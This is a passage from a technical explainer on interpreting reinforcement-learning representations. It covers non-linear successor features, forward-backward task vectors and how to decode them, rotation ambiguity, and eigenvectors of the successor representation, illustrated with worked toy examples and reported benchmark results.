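One remedy is to let the reward be any function of the features, instead of a weighted sum. Shrirao, Priyadarshi and Diddigi (2026), in *Full-Gradient Successor Feature Learning for Multi-Task Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, use a method of this kind that Reinke and Alameda-Pineda introduced. It works like the successor representation, but counts combinations of feature values instead of states. If ξ(s, a, φ) is the expected discounted number of steps with a given combination, and R(φ) is the reward for that combination, then

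Q(s, a) = Σ ξ(s, a, φ)R(φ)

Suppose the parcels are fragile, so a delivery on rough ground earns 0, a delivery on smooth ground earns 1, and rough ground without a delivery earns −0.2. No pair of weights produces all three rewards, since the last two require weights of 1 for a delivery and −0.2 for rough ground, which would give 0.8 for a delivery on rough ground. With ξ, the courier stores a separate prediction for each kind of step and gives each kind its own reward.

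This also makes the numbers easier to interpret. Mixing the parcel and rough-ground features would change the label of a delivery on rough ground from (1, 1) to (0, 1), but it wouldn't change the event's prediction or reward. But ten yes-or-no features have 1,024 combinations, and the agent must learn the reward for each one. The method also can't represent a penalty for noise if φ doesn't record it.

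Shrirao and colleagues trained ξ with a new method that adjusts both sides of the Bellman equation instead of treating one side as a fixed target. Agents trained this way achieved the highest final return in all five test domains. They compared training methods, so the results don't show how much the agents gained from more flexible rewards.

A different remedy keeps the linear formula but changes the weights as the agent moves. *The Laplacian Keyboard* (Chandrasekar and Machado, 2026) uses the eigenvectors of a matrix called the graph Laplacian as features, which vary smoothly across the state space. The agent uses data without rewards to learn these features and a policy for each weight vector w. For a new task, a higher-level policy chooses a w, the agent follows the matching policy for a few steps, and the higher-level policy then chooses again.

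In a small world of four rooms, five such features approximated a reward for reaching a goal. The best policy for the approximate reward never reached the goal. A higher-level policy reached it by following three weight vectors in turn, for up to six steps each. As with the Option Keyboard, each vector described only what the agent was pursuing at the time, and none described the goal.

Chandrasekar and Machado also prove a bound on the error from using only k features. The best achievable values under the true and approximate rewards differ by at most

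‖r‖_G / ((1 − γ)√λₖ)

where ‖r‖_G measures how sharply the reward changes between neighbouring states, and λₖ, which is at most 2, grows as more features are included. Take a reward of 1 at a single square of a grid, for an agent that moves at random to one of four neighbours. Then ‖r‖_G is 1, so at γ = 0.9 the bound can't fall below about 7. The goal itself can't be worth more than 10, even to an agent that stays there forever. The bound is more useful for rewards that change gradually.

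Chandrasekar and Machado tested the method on simulated walking robots. With ten features and one of their three datasets, switching between weight vectors raised scores over a single fixed w by an average of 447% for Walker, 15% for Cheetah and 3% for Quadruped. The comparison also reflects a difference in training, because the higher-level policy trained for 200,000 steps on each task, while the fixed w needed only 10,000 labelled samples. Switching lowered the score in some tasks, which they attribute mainly to following each policy for a fixed number of steps.

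Adding features didn't reliably improve performance with the fixed w. The Quadruped robot did best with a single feature, which captured the height of its torso, and extra features made learning harder. For this robot, the best-performing feature set was also the easiest to interpret.

Cetin, Touati and Ollivier (2025), in *Finer Behavioral Foundation Models via Auto-Regressive Features and Advantage Weighting*, instead make the task description itself non-linear. The agent first computes a coarse description of the reward, and the features for the finer details depend on it. A person would therefore need to know the earlier numbers in the description to interpret a later one.

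### Features that are correct up to a mixture

A larger span doesn't reveal what learned features stand for. For one method, contrastive successor features, there is a proof that the agent can learn the true state of the world, except that its features may be mixed. Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024), in *Can a MISL Fly?*, designed the method to train agents without rewards. The agent follows skills, each labelled by a random vector z of length 1, and learns three things together:

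- The features φ learn to make the change from one step to the next, φ(s₁) − φ(s), point in the direction of the skill the agent was following. The training loss compares the true z with other possible skills, which is what makes the method contrastive.
- The successor features ψ(s, a, z) learn the expected discounted sum of these changes.
- The policy learns to choose actions for which ψ(s, a, z)·z is high, so z plays the role of the reward weights.

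The features have no preferred axes. The skill vectors are equally likely to point in any direction, so if someone rotated all the skills and all the features together, every training loss would stay the same. Two successful training runs could therefore produce features that differ by a rotation. (Forward-backward representations allow similar rotations.)

Reizinger, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025), in *Skill Learning via Policy Diversity Yields Identifiable Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, prove that under certain conditions the features are no more ambiguous than this kind of mixing allows. If s is the true state, then φ = As for some fixed matrix A. The conditions are roughly as follows:

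- The skills are varied enough to span the state space.
- Each change in the true state has length 1. Under a given skill, the changes cluster around that skill's direction, and over all skills they are spread evenly.
- An ideal observer could tell from two consecutive states which skill the agent was following.
- The agent's observations determine the true state.
- Training finds the best possible solution.

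The condition on changes in the true state is demanding. A robot's state includes positions and velocities in different units, and there is no obvious reason why every step should change them by the same total amount. To support the condition, Reizinger and colleagues cite Zheng and colleagues' finding that changes in the learned features have roughly the required distribution. But the theorem assumes this of the true state, and a mixing matrix can turn an uneven distribution of changes in the state into an even one in the features.

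They therefore also tested the conclusion directly in the MuJoCo and DeepMind Control simulators, where the true state is available. They gave the agent as many features as the state has variables, fitted a linear map from features to state, and measured R², the share of the variation in the state that the map explains. When the agent received the state as input, R² was high for both the features and their changes in Half Cheetah, Ant and Quadruped. When the Quadruped agent saw only pixels, R² was still high for the features but more moderate for their changes.

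The pixel result is more impressive, because an agent that receives the state could get a perfect score by copying it, although the training loss doesn't require this. Reizinger and colleagues also added skip connections, which pass information around some of the network's layers, to make the state easier to recover. Even an untrained network with such connections might score fairly well.

The number of skills mattered, as the theorem predicts. At least d + 1 skills are needed to span a space of d dimensions in the required sense. In Ant, an agent with a small, fixed set of skills explored less of the world and had a lower R². A larger fixed set worked well, so the agent didn't need to keep drawing new skills. The skills also have to produce different behaviour. An agent that always acts completely at random moves the same way under every skill, so its movements contain no information about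 z.

With fewer features than state variables, the linear map recovered less of the state, but the agent still did well on new tasks. Good performance is therefore weak evidence that the features contain everything a person might want to know about the state.

When the features equal As and A is invertible, a person can recover a named quantity with a linear probe, a weighted sum of the features fitted to labelled examples. For the courier with mixed features, a few labelled steps would be enough to find that parcels equal the first feature plus the second. Applying that sum to ψ(a) = (−1, 4) gives the correct prediction of 3 parcels. This works even if no single feature means anything by itself. In Ant, one feature might combine the torso's height with the angles and speeds of several joints, and a probe could still recover the height accurately.

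Predictions are easier to recover in this way than weights. One probe is enough to recover the agent's prediction about parcels, but the weight on parcels depends on which other quantities are held fixed. If the second quantity is parcels minus rough ground, instead of rough ground alone, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2 instead of 1 and −0.2. To state what the agent values, a person therefore needs a complete set of named quantities and has to convert all the weights together.

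### The best features and the most separate ones

The features that work best may not be the easiest to interpret. Ollivier worked out which features give the highest expected return when the agent doesn't know its future tasks. The analysis covers three kinds of random reward: independent random rewards everywhere, a single random goal, and rewards of random size scattered over a few states. It assumes a heavy penalty for departing from a reference policy, so the results are approximate.

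The same features were best for all three kinds of task. In general, they are the rewards for which the choice of action matters most, relative to the size of the reward. In a deterministic world with γ close to 1, these are patterns that vary slowly over long distances. At γ = 0, where only the next reward counts, the best features capture differences between neighbouring actions. Ollivier doesn't provide an algorithm for learning the best features.

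An engineer can't tell which features to use by minimizing the average error in the Bellman equation. Ollivier proves that for random goals and for independent random rewards, the expected squared error depends only on the number of independent features. With 100 state–action pairs, any ten independent features give an expected squared error of 90.

Even the best features have no unique meaning, because any invertible linear mixture of them has the same span and lets the agent earn the same return. Finding separate, interpretable features requires a criterion that mixed features would fail.

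Grimm, Higgins and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangled Cumulants Help Successor Representations Transfer to New Tasks*, found a setting in which mixing did affect performance. They used disentangled features, which describe aspects of the world that can change independently, such as an object's horizontal and vertical positions. They divided each feature's range into bins, trained a policy to reach each bin, and combined the policies with GPI. If the agent can change each feature without disturbing the others, it can use GPI to reach any combination of bins. With six positions divided into nine bins each, 54 policies are enough for a million goals, including those that leave some positions unspecified.

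They tested this in Spriteworld, a simple 2D world in which an agent can drag a circle and a square. One agent used the true horizontal and vertical positions, and another used rotated versions of them. The agent with the true positions did considerably better on new tasks. It solved most of them within about 50,000 steps, compared with more than 400,000 for a standard DQN agent, though it had already learned its basic policies.

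Rotation made a difference because dividing a feature into bins isn't a linear operation. A bin of horizontal position is a vertical strip, but a bin of rotated position is a diagonal strip, which no weighted sum of vertical and horizontal strips can produce. The two sets of bins therefore have different spans and basic policies.

The experiment used true positions, so it doesn't show that an agent would learn such features for itself. In Spriteworld the agent also has to move to drag an object, which breaks the theorem's condition, but the method still worked.

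The bins make goals easy to state. A weight of 1 on the rightmost bin for the circle's horizontal position and on the top bin for its vertical position means "move the circle to the top right". But if the agent fits its weights to rewards, the rewards again don't fully determine them. The circle is always in exactly one horizontal bin and one vertical bin, so adding 5 to all the horizontal weights and subtracting 5 from all the vertical ones changes no reward. A person can compare the weights of two horizontal bins, but can't tell from a horizontal and a vertical weight which position matters more.

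## What does a task vector mean in a forward-backward representation?

Successor features need a list of features before they can describe a task, and a poor list limits the rewards the agent can pursue. *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (Touati and Ollivier, 2021) proposes a method that needs no list. The agent explores without any reward and learns two maps, F and B, which form a forward-backward (FB) representation. A user can then supply a reward function, which the agent compresses into a task vector, z. The same vector selects a policy, so the agent can act without further learning or planning.

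The numbers in z have no labels, and interpreting them one by one is nearly hopeless. Converting the whole vector back into a reward function is more informative.

### From visits to a task vector

The successor measure extends the successor representation to continuous worlds by counting time spent in regions instead of visits to single states. M(s, a, X) is the expected discounted time the agent will spend in region X if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Touati and Ollivier include the present step, so the total over the whole state space is again 10 steps at γ = 0.9.

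FB compares this time with the training data. Suppose the courier's policy spends 2 of its 10 discounted steps in a park, and the park makes up 5% of the data. The ratio of the two, m, averages 2/0.05 = 40 in the park and 10 over the data as a whole. If x is a state drawn at random from the data, the value of an action is

Q(s, a) = E[m(s, a, x)r(x)]

With a reward of 1 in the park and 0 elsewhere, this gives 0.05 × 40 = 2, the time spent in the park.

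Storing m for every present state, future state and policy would take far too much memory. FB approximates it with the product of two short vectors, F for the present and B for the future:

m(s, a, x) ≈ F(s, a, z)·B(x)

F takes z as an input because future visits depend on the policy, and z specifies the policy. F doesn't depend on x, so it can come out of the average:

Q(s, a) = E[F(s, a, z)·B(x)r(x)] = F(s, a, z)·E[r(x)B(x)]

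The last factor contains everything about the reward that the agent uses, and Touati and Ollivier make it the task vector:

z = E[r(x)B(x)]

The task vector z is an average of the embeddings B(x), weighted by reward. A state with a high reward moves z towards its embedding, and a state with a penalty moves z away. For a single goal state g, the agent can use z = B(g).

The policy takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z)·z. If the approximation of m is exact, this product is the value of taking action a in state s and then following the policy. A policy is optimal if it always takes the action with the highest value under that same policy, so an exact FB representation contains an optimal policy for every reward function.

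### Training without rewards

F and B learn m from the same kind of Bellman equation as the successor representation. At each update the agent draws a move from its data (state s, action a, next state s₁), an unrelated state x, and a random z. It then reduces the loss

E[(F(s, a, z)·B(x) − γF̄(s₁, a₁, z)·B̄(x))²] − 2E[F(s, a, z)·B(s)]

Here a₁ is the action that the policy for z takes in s₁, and the bars mark slowly updated copies of the networks. The first term makes predictions from successive states agree. Networks that output zero everywhere would satisfy the first term perfectly, but the second term, which represents the current visit, favours a large product between a state's F and its own B. An extra loss pushes the average square of each coordinate of B towards 1 and the average product of each pair of coordinates towards 0.

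This training uses no reward. The random vectors serve as tasks, and the agent learns how it would act for each one before anyone requests that task.

### A task vector as a clock hand

Touati and Ollivier describe a world small enough to work through by hand. Suppose it has 12 squares arranged like the hours on a clock. The agent can move one square in either direction or stay put. Let B(x) be the position of square x on the clock face, written as (right, up), so 3 o'clock is (1, 0) and 12 o'clock is (0, 1). Let F be the position of the square that an action leads to.

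If the reward is at 3 o'clock, z points to 3 o'clock. F·z is highest for the action that brings the agent closest to that direction, so the agent takes the shortest route. Two numbers are enough for the agent to reach any of the 12 squares, and 2n numbers are enough on an n-dimensional grid whose edges wrap around.

In this world z is fully readable and the agent acts perfectly, but the predictions it acts on are wrong. F·B should be proportional to the time the agent will spend in a square. Here it is the cosine of an angle, which is negative for squares on the opposite side of the clock.

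### Turning the vector back into maps

To recover a reward from z, we can fit reward weights by least squares as before, with B as the features. This gives w = E[BBᵀ]⁻¹E[rB], and the second factor is z. The implied reward is therefore

r̂(x) = B(x)·E[BBᵀ]⁻¹z

When training has fully normalised B, the matrix in the middle becomes the identity and the map is B(x)·z. Only in this case is z equal to the reward weights w for B.

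Suppose the reward on the clock is 1 at 3 o'clock and 0 elsewhere, and the data cover all squares equally. The implied reward is 0.17 at 3 o'clock, 0.14 at 2 and 4, 0 at 12 and 6, and −0.17 at 9. The reward has spread to the squares around 3 o'clock, and the far side now has a penalty that wasn't in the original. The implied reward's mean squared value is only a sixth of the original's, yet the best policy is the same.

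With rewards of 1 at both 2 and 4 o'clock, the policy does change. The implied reward is 0.25 at each of those squares and 0.29 at 3 o'clock, where the true reward is 0. The agent walks to 3 o'clock and stays there, collecting nothing, because the implied reward is higher there. Touati and Ollivier prove more generally that, for a given B, if F has fully learned to match it, the policy for z is optimal for the implied reward. The implied reward can therefore be a better guide to what the agent is pursuing than the reward the user entered.

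A second map shows where the agent expects to go. For a given state, action and task vector, F(s, a, z)·B(x) estimates how much time the agent will spend near x, relative to how often states near x appear in the data. In *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning*, Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues (2026) average F over the agent's starting states to get such a map for a whole policy. Because the product of the two learned vectors can be negative, which an amount of time can't be, they pass the result through a function that makes it positive.

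Multiplying the expected time at each place by the implied reward there, and averaging over the data, gives exactly F·z, the number the agent uses to rank its actions. A person can therefore divide an action's value among places on a map, much as the courier's owner could divide it between parcels and rough ground. The user's original reward gives the same total, because it has the same z, but the total may be divided differently. In the clock example, none of the value would come from 3 o'clock.

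The maps are easiest to read when B receives only a few quantities that a person understands. In a version of the video game Ms. Pacman, Touati and Ollivier gave B just the player's position, while F still received the full screen. Any reward that depends only on position can then be drawn as a map of the maze, but the agent can't pursue rewards that depend on anything else.

### Same task, different vector

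Turning the clock face by 90 degrees changes every coordinate of B, F and z, but not the squares, predictions or choices. As with successor features, any invertible mixture of the coordinates can be undone, though here F must also take the mixed z as its input. Normalising B rules out the stretched and skewed versions but still allows rotations. The seventh number in z could therefore be large in one training run and zero in the next, even if the task is the same and the representations are equally good.

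Applying the same rotation to all task vectors doesn't change the angles between them. If B is normalised, the dot product of two task vectors equals the average product of their implied rewards, so two vectors that point the same way describe similar tasks. An engineer can use the angle to compare tasks within one trained model, even if the individual coordinates have no meaning.

In a task that never ends, adding a constant to the reward at every step changes the value of every policy by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same. But Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) show in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that the task vector z does change. If z₁ is the vector for a reward of 1 everywhere, adding a constant c to the reward adds cz₁ to z.

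On the original clock, z₁ is zero because the positions of the 12 squares cancel. Suppose B has a third coordinate that always equals 1. The vector for a reward at 3 o'clock is now (0.08, 0, 0.08), and adding 1 to every reward changes it to (0.08, 0, 1.08). If the agent rescales its task vectors to length 1, as many implementations do up to a fixed factor, the coordinate pointing to 3 o'clock shrinks from 0.71 to 0.08. An exact representation gives the same F for both vectors, and Zheng and colleagues use this to test whether training has succeeded. A network that has only approximately learned F may treat them as different tasks. The constant raises every place on the implied reward map equally, so only the differences between places matter.

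The data distribution also affects z. A place that appears twice as often in the data counts twice as much in the average, even though the user may not care about it more than any other. F compensates for this if the agent computes z from the same distribution it trained on. If the labelled rewards come from a different distribution, Touati and Ollivier first fit a reward model to them and then average that model over the training distribution.

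In practice, agents may not use the plain average. Zheng and colleagues, following earlier work, multiplied each labelled reward by a weight that grows exponentially with it before computing z on the benchmarks described below. At one of their settings, a state with reward 1 counts about 300 times as much as a state with reward 0.5, instead of twice as much. Decoding such a vector shows where the very best states are, but it doesn't reliably show how the user values the second-best ones.

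### Rewards that leave no trace

If the two-number clock has a reward of 1 at 12 and 6 o'clock and a penalty of 1 at 3 and 9, the embeddings cancel and z is zero. The agent then has no preference between any two actions, even though staying at 12 o'clock is worth 10 at γ = 0.9.

Zheng and colleagues prove that an exact FB representation needs at least as many dimensions as there are state-action pairs. If z has fewer, some non-zero reward has a task vector of zero, and the agent loses all information about that task. Multiplying the reward by 1,000 multiplies its true value by 1,000 but leaves the prediction at zero, so the absolute error has no upper limit. The error relative to the size of the reward is limited, because no value can exceed the largest reward divided by 1 − γ. In continuous worlds the required dimension is infinite, and a bigger network doesn't help.

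How much this matters depends on which rewards FB treats as zero. Touati and Ollivier had already pointed out that it does this to any reward uncorrelated with B. They expect training to capture rewards that vary smoothly over long distances first, and to blur local detail. Their experiments were consistent with this. In a maze of four rooms, an agent with 25 dimensions often stopped right next to its goal, and with 75 the blurring was much milder. About 100 dimensions were enough to navigate Ms. Pacman from pixels, even though the number of possible screens is enormous. With longer vectors, adding B for two equally good goals also sent the agent to the nearer one.

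Approximate representations have only a loose guarantee. If F·B is wrong by at most ε on average over the data, from every starting point, the agent loses at most 3ε/(1 − γ) times the largest reward. At γ = 0.9, the ratio that F·B approximates averages 10, and an average error of 0.1 could reduce the agent's return by 3 times the largest reward, out of a possible 10 times.

More dimensions also have drawbacks. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* measured the sources of error in a four-room grid of 104 squares. As the dimension grew, the error from compressing m into two short vectors fell, but the learned F and B strayed further from the best ones available. A longer z also needs more labelled rewards. With a perfect model and ten reward samples, the agent would optimise as if only those ten states had any reward. A shorter vector smooths the estimated reward across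 states.

As with fitted weights, the difference between the original reward and the implied reward shows how much z leaves out. A small z doesn't necessarily mean that it leaves out a lot, because the original reward may itself be small.

### Does training find the right maps?

In ordinary policy evaluation, the Bellman update is a contraction, meaning that each application shrinks the distance between any two sets of estimates to at most γ times what it was. Repeated updates therefore converge on a single answer. Zheng and colleagues prove that the FB update is not a contraction.

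Their proof uses the rotation again. It makes a second pair of maps by rotating the outputs of F and B but leaving the input z unchanged. Every product F·B is the same in both pairs, so the distance between their predictions is zero. But the policy maximises F·z, and z hasn't rotated, so the two pairs may lead to different actions. After one update, their predictions differ. A contraction can't turn a distance of zero into a positive one, so the update isn't a contraction. The usual proof of convergence therefore doesn't apply, but Zheng and colleagues leave open whether training converges anyway.

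They tested this in a world with three states and three actions, where they could calculate the correct predictions. They gave FB nine dimensions, which were enough for an exact solution. After 100,000 training steps, FB's squared error in the visit ratio had settled near 0.04, and its policies still differed slightly from the optimal ones. These problems persisted when they changed the learning rate, the network design and the degree of randomness in the policy, and also appeared in a second small world with five states.

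Zheng and colleagues then removed the circularity with a variant called one-step FB, which learns the visits of a single fixed policy, the one that collected the data. F no longer takes z as an input, and the agent picks the action with the highest F(s, a)·z. In the three-state world, all the errors fell to 10⁻⁷ or less within 40,000 steps. The comparison favors the variant, because it had to fit only one fixed table, while FB had to fit the visits of infinitely many policies that changed as it learned.

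The variant also changes the meaning of F·z, which is now the value of taking an action and then following the behavior recorded in the data. An agent that keeps choosing the action with the highest F·z will depart from that behavior, so its visit map doesn't show where it will go. The courier had the same problem when it ranked roads under a policy it no longer followed. *A Unified Framework* adds that this way of choosing improves on the old policy by one step but isn't guaranteed to find the best policy.

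The variant did well on larger problems, but not on all of them. The table gives average scores from Zheng and colleagues. The first four rows are returns, with a maximum of 250 for the Jaco arm and 1,000 for the other three. The remaining rows are success rates in per cent. The last column gives the best score from five other methods.

| Tasks | FB | One-step FB | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
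| Walker | 400 | 379 | 619 |
| Cheetah | 271 | 378 | 187 |
| Quadruped | 246 | 645 | 546 |
| Jaco arm | 10 | 22 | 23 |
| Large ant maze | 25 | 30 | 34 |
| Ant maze with teleporters | 16 | 11 | 29 |
| Moving a cube | 2 | 3 | 30 |
| Arranging a scene | 6 | 8 | 19 |
| Moving a cube, from images | 12 | 14 | 13 |
| Arranging a scene, from images | 13 | 16 | 11 |

One-step FB scored 1.4 times as high as FB on average, or about 1.2 times without Quadruped and Jaco. It scored lower than FB on Walker and in the maze with teleporters, but by less than the spread between training runs. Both did badly at moving a cube using state readings, where another method succeeded ten times as often. So the cleaner mathematics brought moderate gains, and FB was still useful in bigger environments even though it failed to converge exactly in a toy one.

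### Prompting a humanoid

Researchers call agents of this kind behavioural foundation models, by analogy with language models, because they train for a long time without a task and are then given a prompt. Meta Motivo, which controls a simulated human body, accepts a reward function, a target pose or a recorded motion as a prompt. BFM-Zero applies the same approach to a physical humanoid robot. Each prompt is converted into one or more task vectors. A reward becomes a weighted average of embeddings, a pose becomes the embedding of that pose, and a motion becomes a series of vectors, each averaging the embeddings of the next few frames.

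A person can therefore write a z in three ways and, whichever they use, read it as a reward for being in certain states. This reading leaves some things out. A z averaged over several frames doesn't record their order, although the limb speeds in each frame give some indication of it. Meta Motivo's training also favours movements that resemble human motion capture. That preference is built into the policies and doesn't appear in z, so the implied reward map for "move to the left" wouldn't explain why the body walks instead of rolling.

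RLZero derives the task vector z from a sentence. A video model generates a clip of what the sentence describes, the system matches the frames to states the agent has seen, and the embeddings of those states determine z. No step maps words directly to coordinates of z. If the agent gets "do a cartwheel" wrong, the error may come from the clip, the matching or the FB representation. Decoding z can at least show which states the agent was ultimately asked to imitate.

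### When a different vector works better

The formula for z is optimal only if F and B are exact. Asadulaev and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 that found the computed vector can be systematically worse than others the model contains. Because of training errors, the formula can produce a vector in a poor region of the space even when a good policy exists elsewhere in it.

Several methods therefore start from the computed z and search for a better one. Two earlier methods, ReLA and LoLA, let the agent act in its environment and adjust z based on the results. Asadulaev and colleagues use the visit map instead, so they need no new experience. For each candidate z, they estimate how often its policy would visit each state in the data, and weight the known rewards by that estimate. They then make small changes to z to raise this estimated return, penalizing extreme weights and large departures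 from the original vector. They report consistent gains in simulated robot control, long mazes and the imitation of human motion.

The formula used one vector for both the task and the policy. After the search, the original vector still describes the task, while the improved one specifies the policy that performs best on it. Decoding the improved vector gives the reward for which that policy would be optimal if F and B were exact, but the search was needed because they aren't. The original vector is therefore the one to decode to find out what the agent is meant to achieve, and the improved one is the one to use in the visit map to predict where it will go. Borsa and colleagues drew the same distinction between a policy's z and a task's w.

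### Objectives that no reward expresses

Some goals aren't sums of rewards but concern an agent's visits as a whole, such as exploring evenly or copying the proportions of time that a person spends in different rooms. Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues (2026) point out in *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* that standard FB may not contain a suitable policy for such goals. In a world with one state and two actions, for example, the most exploratory policy picks each action half the time. FB has an optimal policy for any reward, but that policy may pick the same action every time.

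Their version, Soft FB, adds a bonus for randomness to the value of each policy. They rescale z so that its length stays below 1. At length zero the agent acts completely at random, and as the length approaches 1 it becomes almost deterministic. The direction of z therefore gives the reward, and its length determines how strictly the agent pursues it. Filos and colleagues interpreted the length of their inferred reward weights in much the same way, but in Soft FB the length has this meaning because the agent is trained that way.

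Bagatella and colleagues prove that, with exact training, the policy for some task vector z comes as close as desired to the best policy for any smooth objective of this kind. The agent's behaviour is also more varied, because it can mix actions in any proportion. Nobody has a formula for the right vector, so the agent tries many and uses the objective to score the visits each would produce. The chosen vector still decodes into a reward map. For "explore evenly", that map would show a reward the user never specified, chosen because it spreads the visits out when combined with the right amount of randomness.

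### Can single directions have names?

The vector z₁ stands for a constant reward, and an engineer can find it by averaging B over the data. The same method gives a direction for any quantity that someone can measure. For example, weighting each embedding by the height of a robot's torso before averaging gives the task vector for height. The engineer can then check how closely another task's vector aligns with it. The implied map shows how much of the measured quantity is kept in B.

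Naming a given direction is harder. Decoding a single coordinate of z gives a map of the states where that coordinate of B is high, but an equally good model with rotated coordinates would give different maps. Touati and Ollivier plotted their embeddings of a maze in two dimensions and found that states on opposite sides of a wall lay far apart. The plot shows what the embeddings as a whole capture about the maze, but not what any single coordinate means. It is unclear whether anyone has named the individual directions of a large trained model.

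Before anyone could interpret the individual coordinates of a task vector, something would have to fix the axes. Touati and Ollivier note that, for a single policy, a standard decomposition of the successor measure can do this by ordering directions by how much of the measure each explains. FB uses the same B for all its policies, so in general no choice of axes will suit them all. One-step FB represents only one policy, and Zheng and colleagues show that this decomposition is an exact solution to its training problem. However, any rotation of that solution has the same loss, so an engineer would have to carry out the decomposition after training to fix the axes.

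## Do eigenvectors of the successor representation give a readable map?

For an agent that keeps to one policy, each eigenvector of the successor representation (SR) assigns a number to every state, based only on the policy and the dynamics. Unlike the coordinates of a task vector in an FB representation, an eigenvector is usually the same in every training run, apart from its sign. The leading eigenvectors often show patterns that are easy to recognise. For example, the numbers may change gradually from one end of a corridor to the other, or differ between two rooms. But these patterns show where a particular policy tends to go, which a person can mistake for the layout of the world or the agent's goals.

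### A corridor of four states

Let P be the table of one-step moves, in which P(s, x) is the probability that the agent goes from s to x in one step. P² then gives the probabilities two steps ahead, P³ three steps ahead, and so on. If the count of visits includes the present state, the SR is

M = I + γP + γ²P² + … = (I − γP)⁻¹

where the identity matrix I stands for the visit to the present state.

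Now attach a number to every state and call the list v. The product Pv replaces each state's number with the average of the numbers the agent will find one step later. If this averaging only rescales v, so that Pv = λv, then v is an eigenvector of P and λ is its eigenvalue. Averaging twice multiplies v by λ², so

Mv = (1 + γλ + γ²λ² + …)v = v/(1 − γλ)

P and the SR therefore share their eigenvectors but have different eigenvalues. If the SR doesn't count the present state, its eigenvalues become λ/(1 − γλ) and its eigenvectors stay the same.

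For example, an agent in a corridor of four states steps left or right at random. At each end, half its steps hit the wall and leave it in place. With γ = 0.9, the eigenvectors are as follows.

| Eigenvalue of P | Eigenvalue of the SR | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.707 | 2.75 | 0.92 | 0.38 | −0.38 | −0.92 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.71 | −0.71 | −0.71 | 0.71 |
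| −0.707 | 0.61 | 0.38 | −0.92 | 0.92 | −0.38 |

The pattern in the top row is constant, so it doesn't distinguish between positions. The second eigenvector orders the states from end to end but doesn't space them quite evenly, since its value changes by 0.77 over the middle step and by 0.54 over each outer step. The third separates the ends from the middle but has the same value at both ends, and the fourth changes sign at every step.

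These patterns are also eigenvectors of the graph Laplacian, a matrix that measures how sharply a pattern changes between neighbouring states. When every move is as likely as its reverse, as it is here, the Laplacian is I − P, with eigenvalues μ = 1 − λ (0, 0.29, 1 and 1.71). The patterns with the largest SR eigenvalues are therefore the smoothest.

### Two rooms and a door

Suppose two rooms, each a two-by-two block of squares, are joined by a single doorway square. The agent picks one of four directions at random and stays put if it hits a wall. In one room, the second eigenvector is 1 in the corner furthest from the door, 0.91 in the two squares next to that corner, and 0.64 in the square beside the door. It is 0 in the doorway, and the other room has the same numbers with a minus sign.

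A person could label this pattern "which room". It also reflects the wall. Two squares on opposite sides of the wall have the values 0.91 and −0.91. They are two squares apart in a straight line, but the agent needs four steps to get from one to the other. The values at opposite corners of the same room differ by at most 0.36.

The labels become harder to find with more rooms. In a row of four rooms with narrow doors, the four smoothest patterns roughly match those of the four-state corridor, with one value per room, so none singles out a room.

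### Values, skills and grid cells

In 2005, Sridhar Mahadevan proposed using the smoothest eigenvectors as building blocks for value functions and called them proto-value functions. If the corridor has a reward of 1 in state 1, the values of the four states under the random walk are 3.97, 2.63, 1.87 and 1.53. Using only the two smoothest eigenvectors gives 3.67, 2.99, 2.01 and 1.33, which is close and in the right order. If the reward moves to state 4, the weight on the second eigenvector changes sign but the eigenvector stays the same, because the information about what the agent should value is all in the weights.

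Eigenvectors can also define skills. *A Study of Value-Aware Eigenoptions* (Kotamreddy and Machado, 2025) describes an eigenoption as a skill for which the agent receives an artificial reward equal to the increase in the eigenvector, v(s₁) − v(s), and which stops when the agent can gain no more. If the sign of the two-room eigenvector is reversed, an agent that starts in the far corner of the originally positive room receives 0.09, 0.26 and 0.64 on its way to the doorway, then 0.64, 0.26 and 0.09 on its way to the opposite corner. The largest rewards come from going through the doorway, which a random walk seldom does.

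Kotamreddy and Machado tested eigenoptions in worlds of four and nine rooms. With options computed in advance, an agent that learned how valuable each option was for its task reached the goal sooner in nearly all layouts than an agent that used the options only to explore. Options that the agent discovered while learning were less reliable. In some bad runs, the agent came close to the goal, but another option took over and moved it away.

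Neuroscientists have suggested that brains use similar patterns. In 2017, Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman proposed that place cells in the hippocampus, each of which fires around a certain location, encode the SR, and that grid cells in the nearby entorhinal cortex correspond to its eigenvectors. *Grid Cells as Spectral Successor Features* (Côté-Gauthier, Precup and Prémont-Schwarz, 2026) bases its method on this proposal. The match can only be approximate, because the eigenvectors of a random walk in an open rectangular room are products of cosine waves, which make chequered patterns with negative values, whereas grid cells fire in a triangular lattice and their firing rates can't be negative. A single grid cell also fires at many locations, so an observer couldn't work out where the animal is from that cell's activity alone.

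### How the map can mislead

An eigenvector's sign is arbitrary, because −v satisfies the same equation as v. A weight of +0.65 on the corridor's second eigenvector could favour the left end in one run and the right end in the next, so an observer can't interpret a weight without looking at the eigenvector. Côté-Gauthier and colleagues' agent recomputes its eigenvectors as it explores and has to match their signs to the previous set each time.

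Equal eigenvalues cause more serious ambiguity. In a square room, the left-to-right pattern has the same eigenvalue as the top-to-bottom one. Any mixture of them, such as a diagonal pattern, is also an eigenvector, and small errors in the data can determine which mixture the agent finds.

The map also depends on the policy that gathered the data. Suppose the agent in the four-state corridor rarely crosses the middle. From either middle state, it crosses on only 5% of its steps and stays put on another 45%. The second eigenvector becomes (1, 0.90, −0.90, −1), which looks like two rooms with a narrow door. The corridor has no door, but a person looking only at the eigenvector couldn't tell whether a wall or the agent's habit caused the pattern. Machado and colleagues describe a cycle in which this dependence is useful. The agent learns an option that leads to the edge of the region it has explored,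 uses it to gather new data, and then learns a new map, which differs from the old one even if the environment hasn't changed.

Côté-Gauthier and colleagues removed much of this dependence in a small grid. One version of their agent recorded only whether it had ever made each move. Once it had tried every move, its map matched that of a uniform random walk. Another version counted how often it made each move, so its map reflected its habits. The version without counts performed better.

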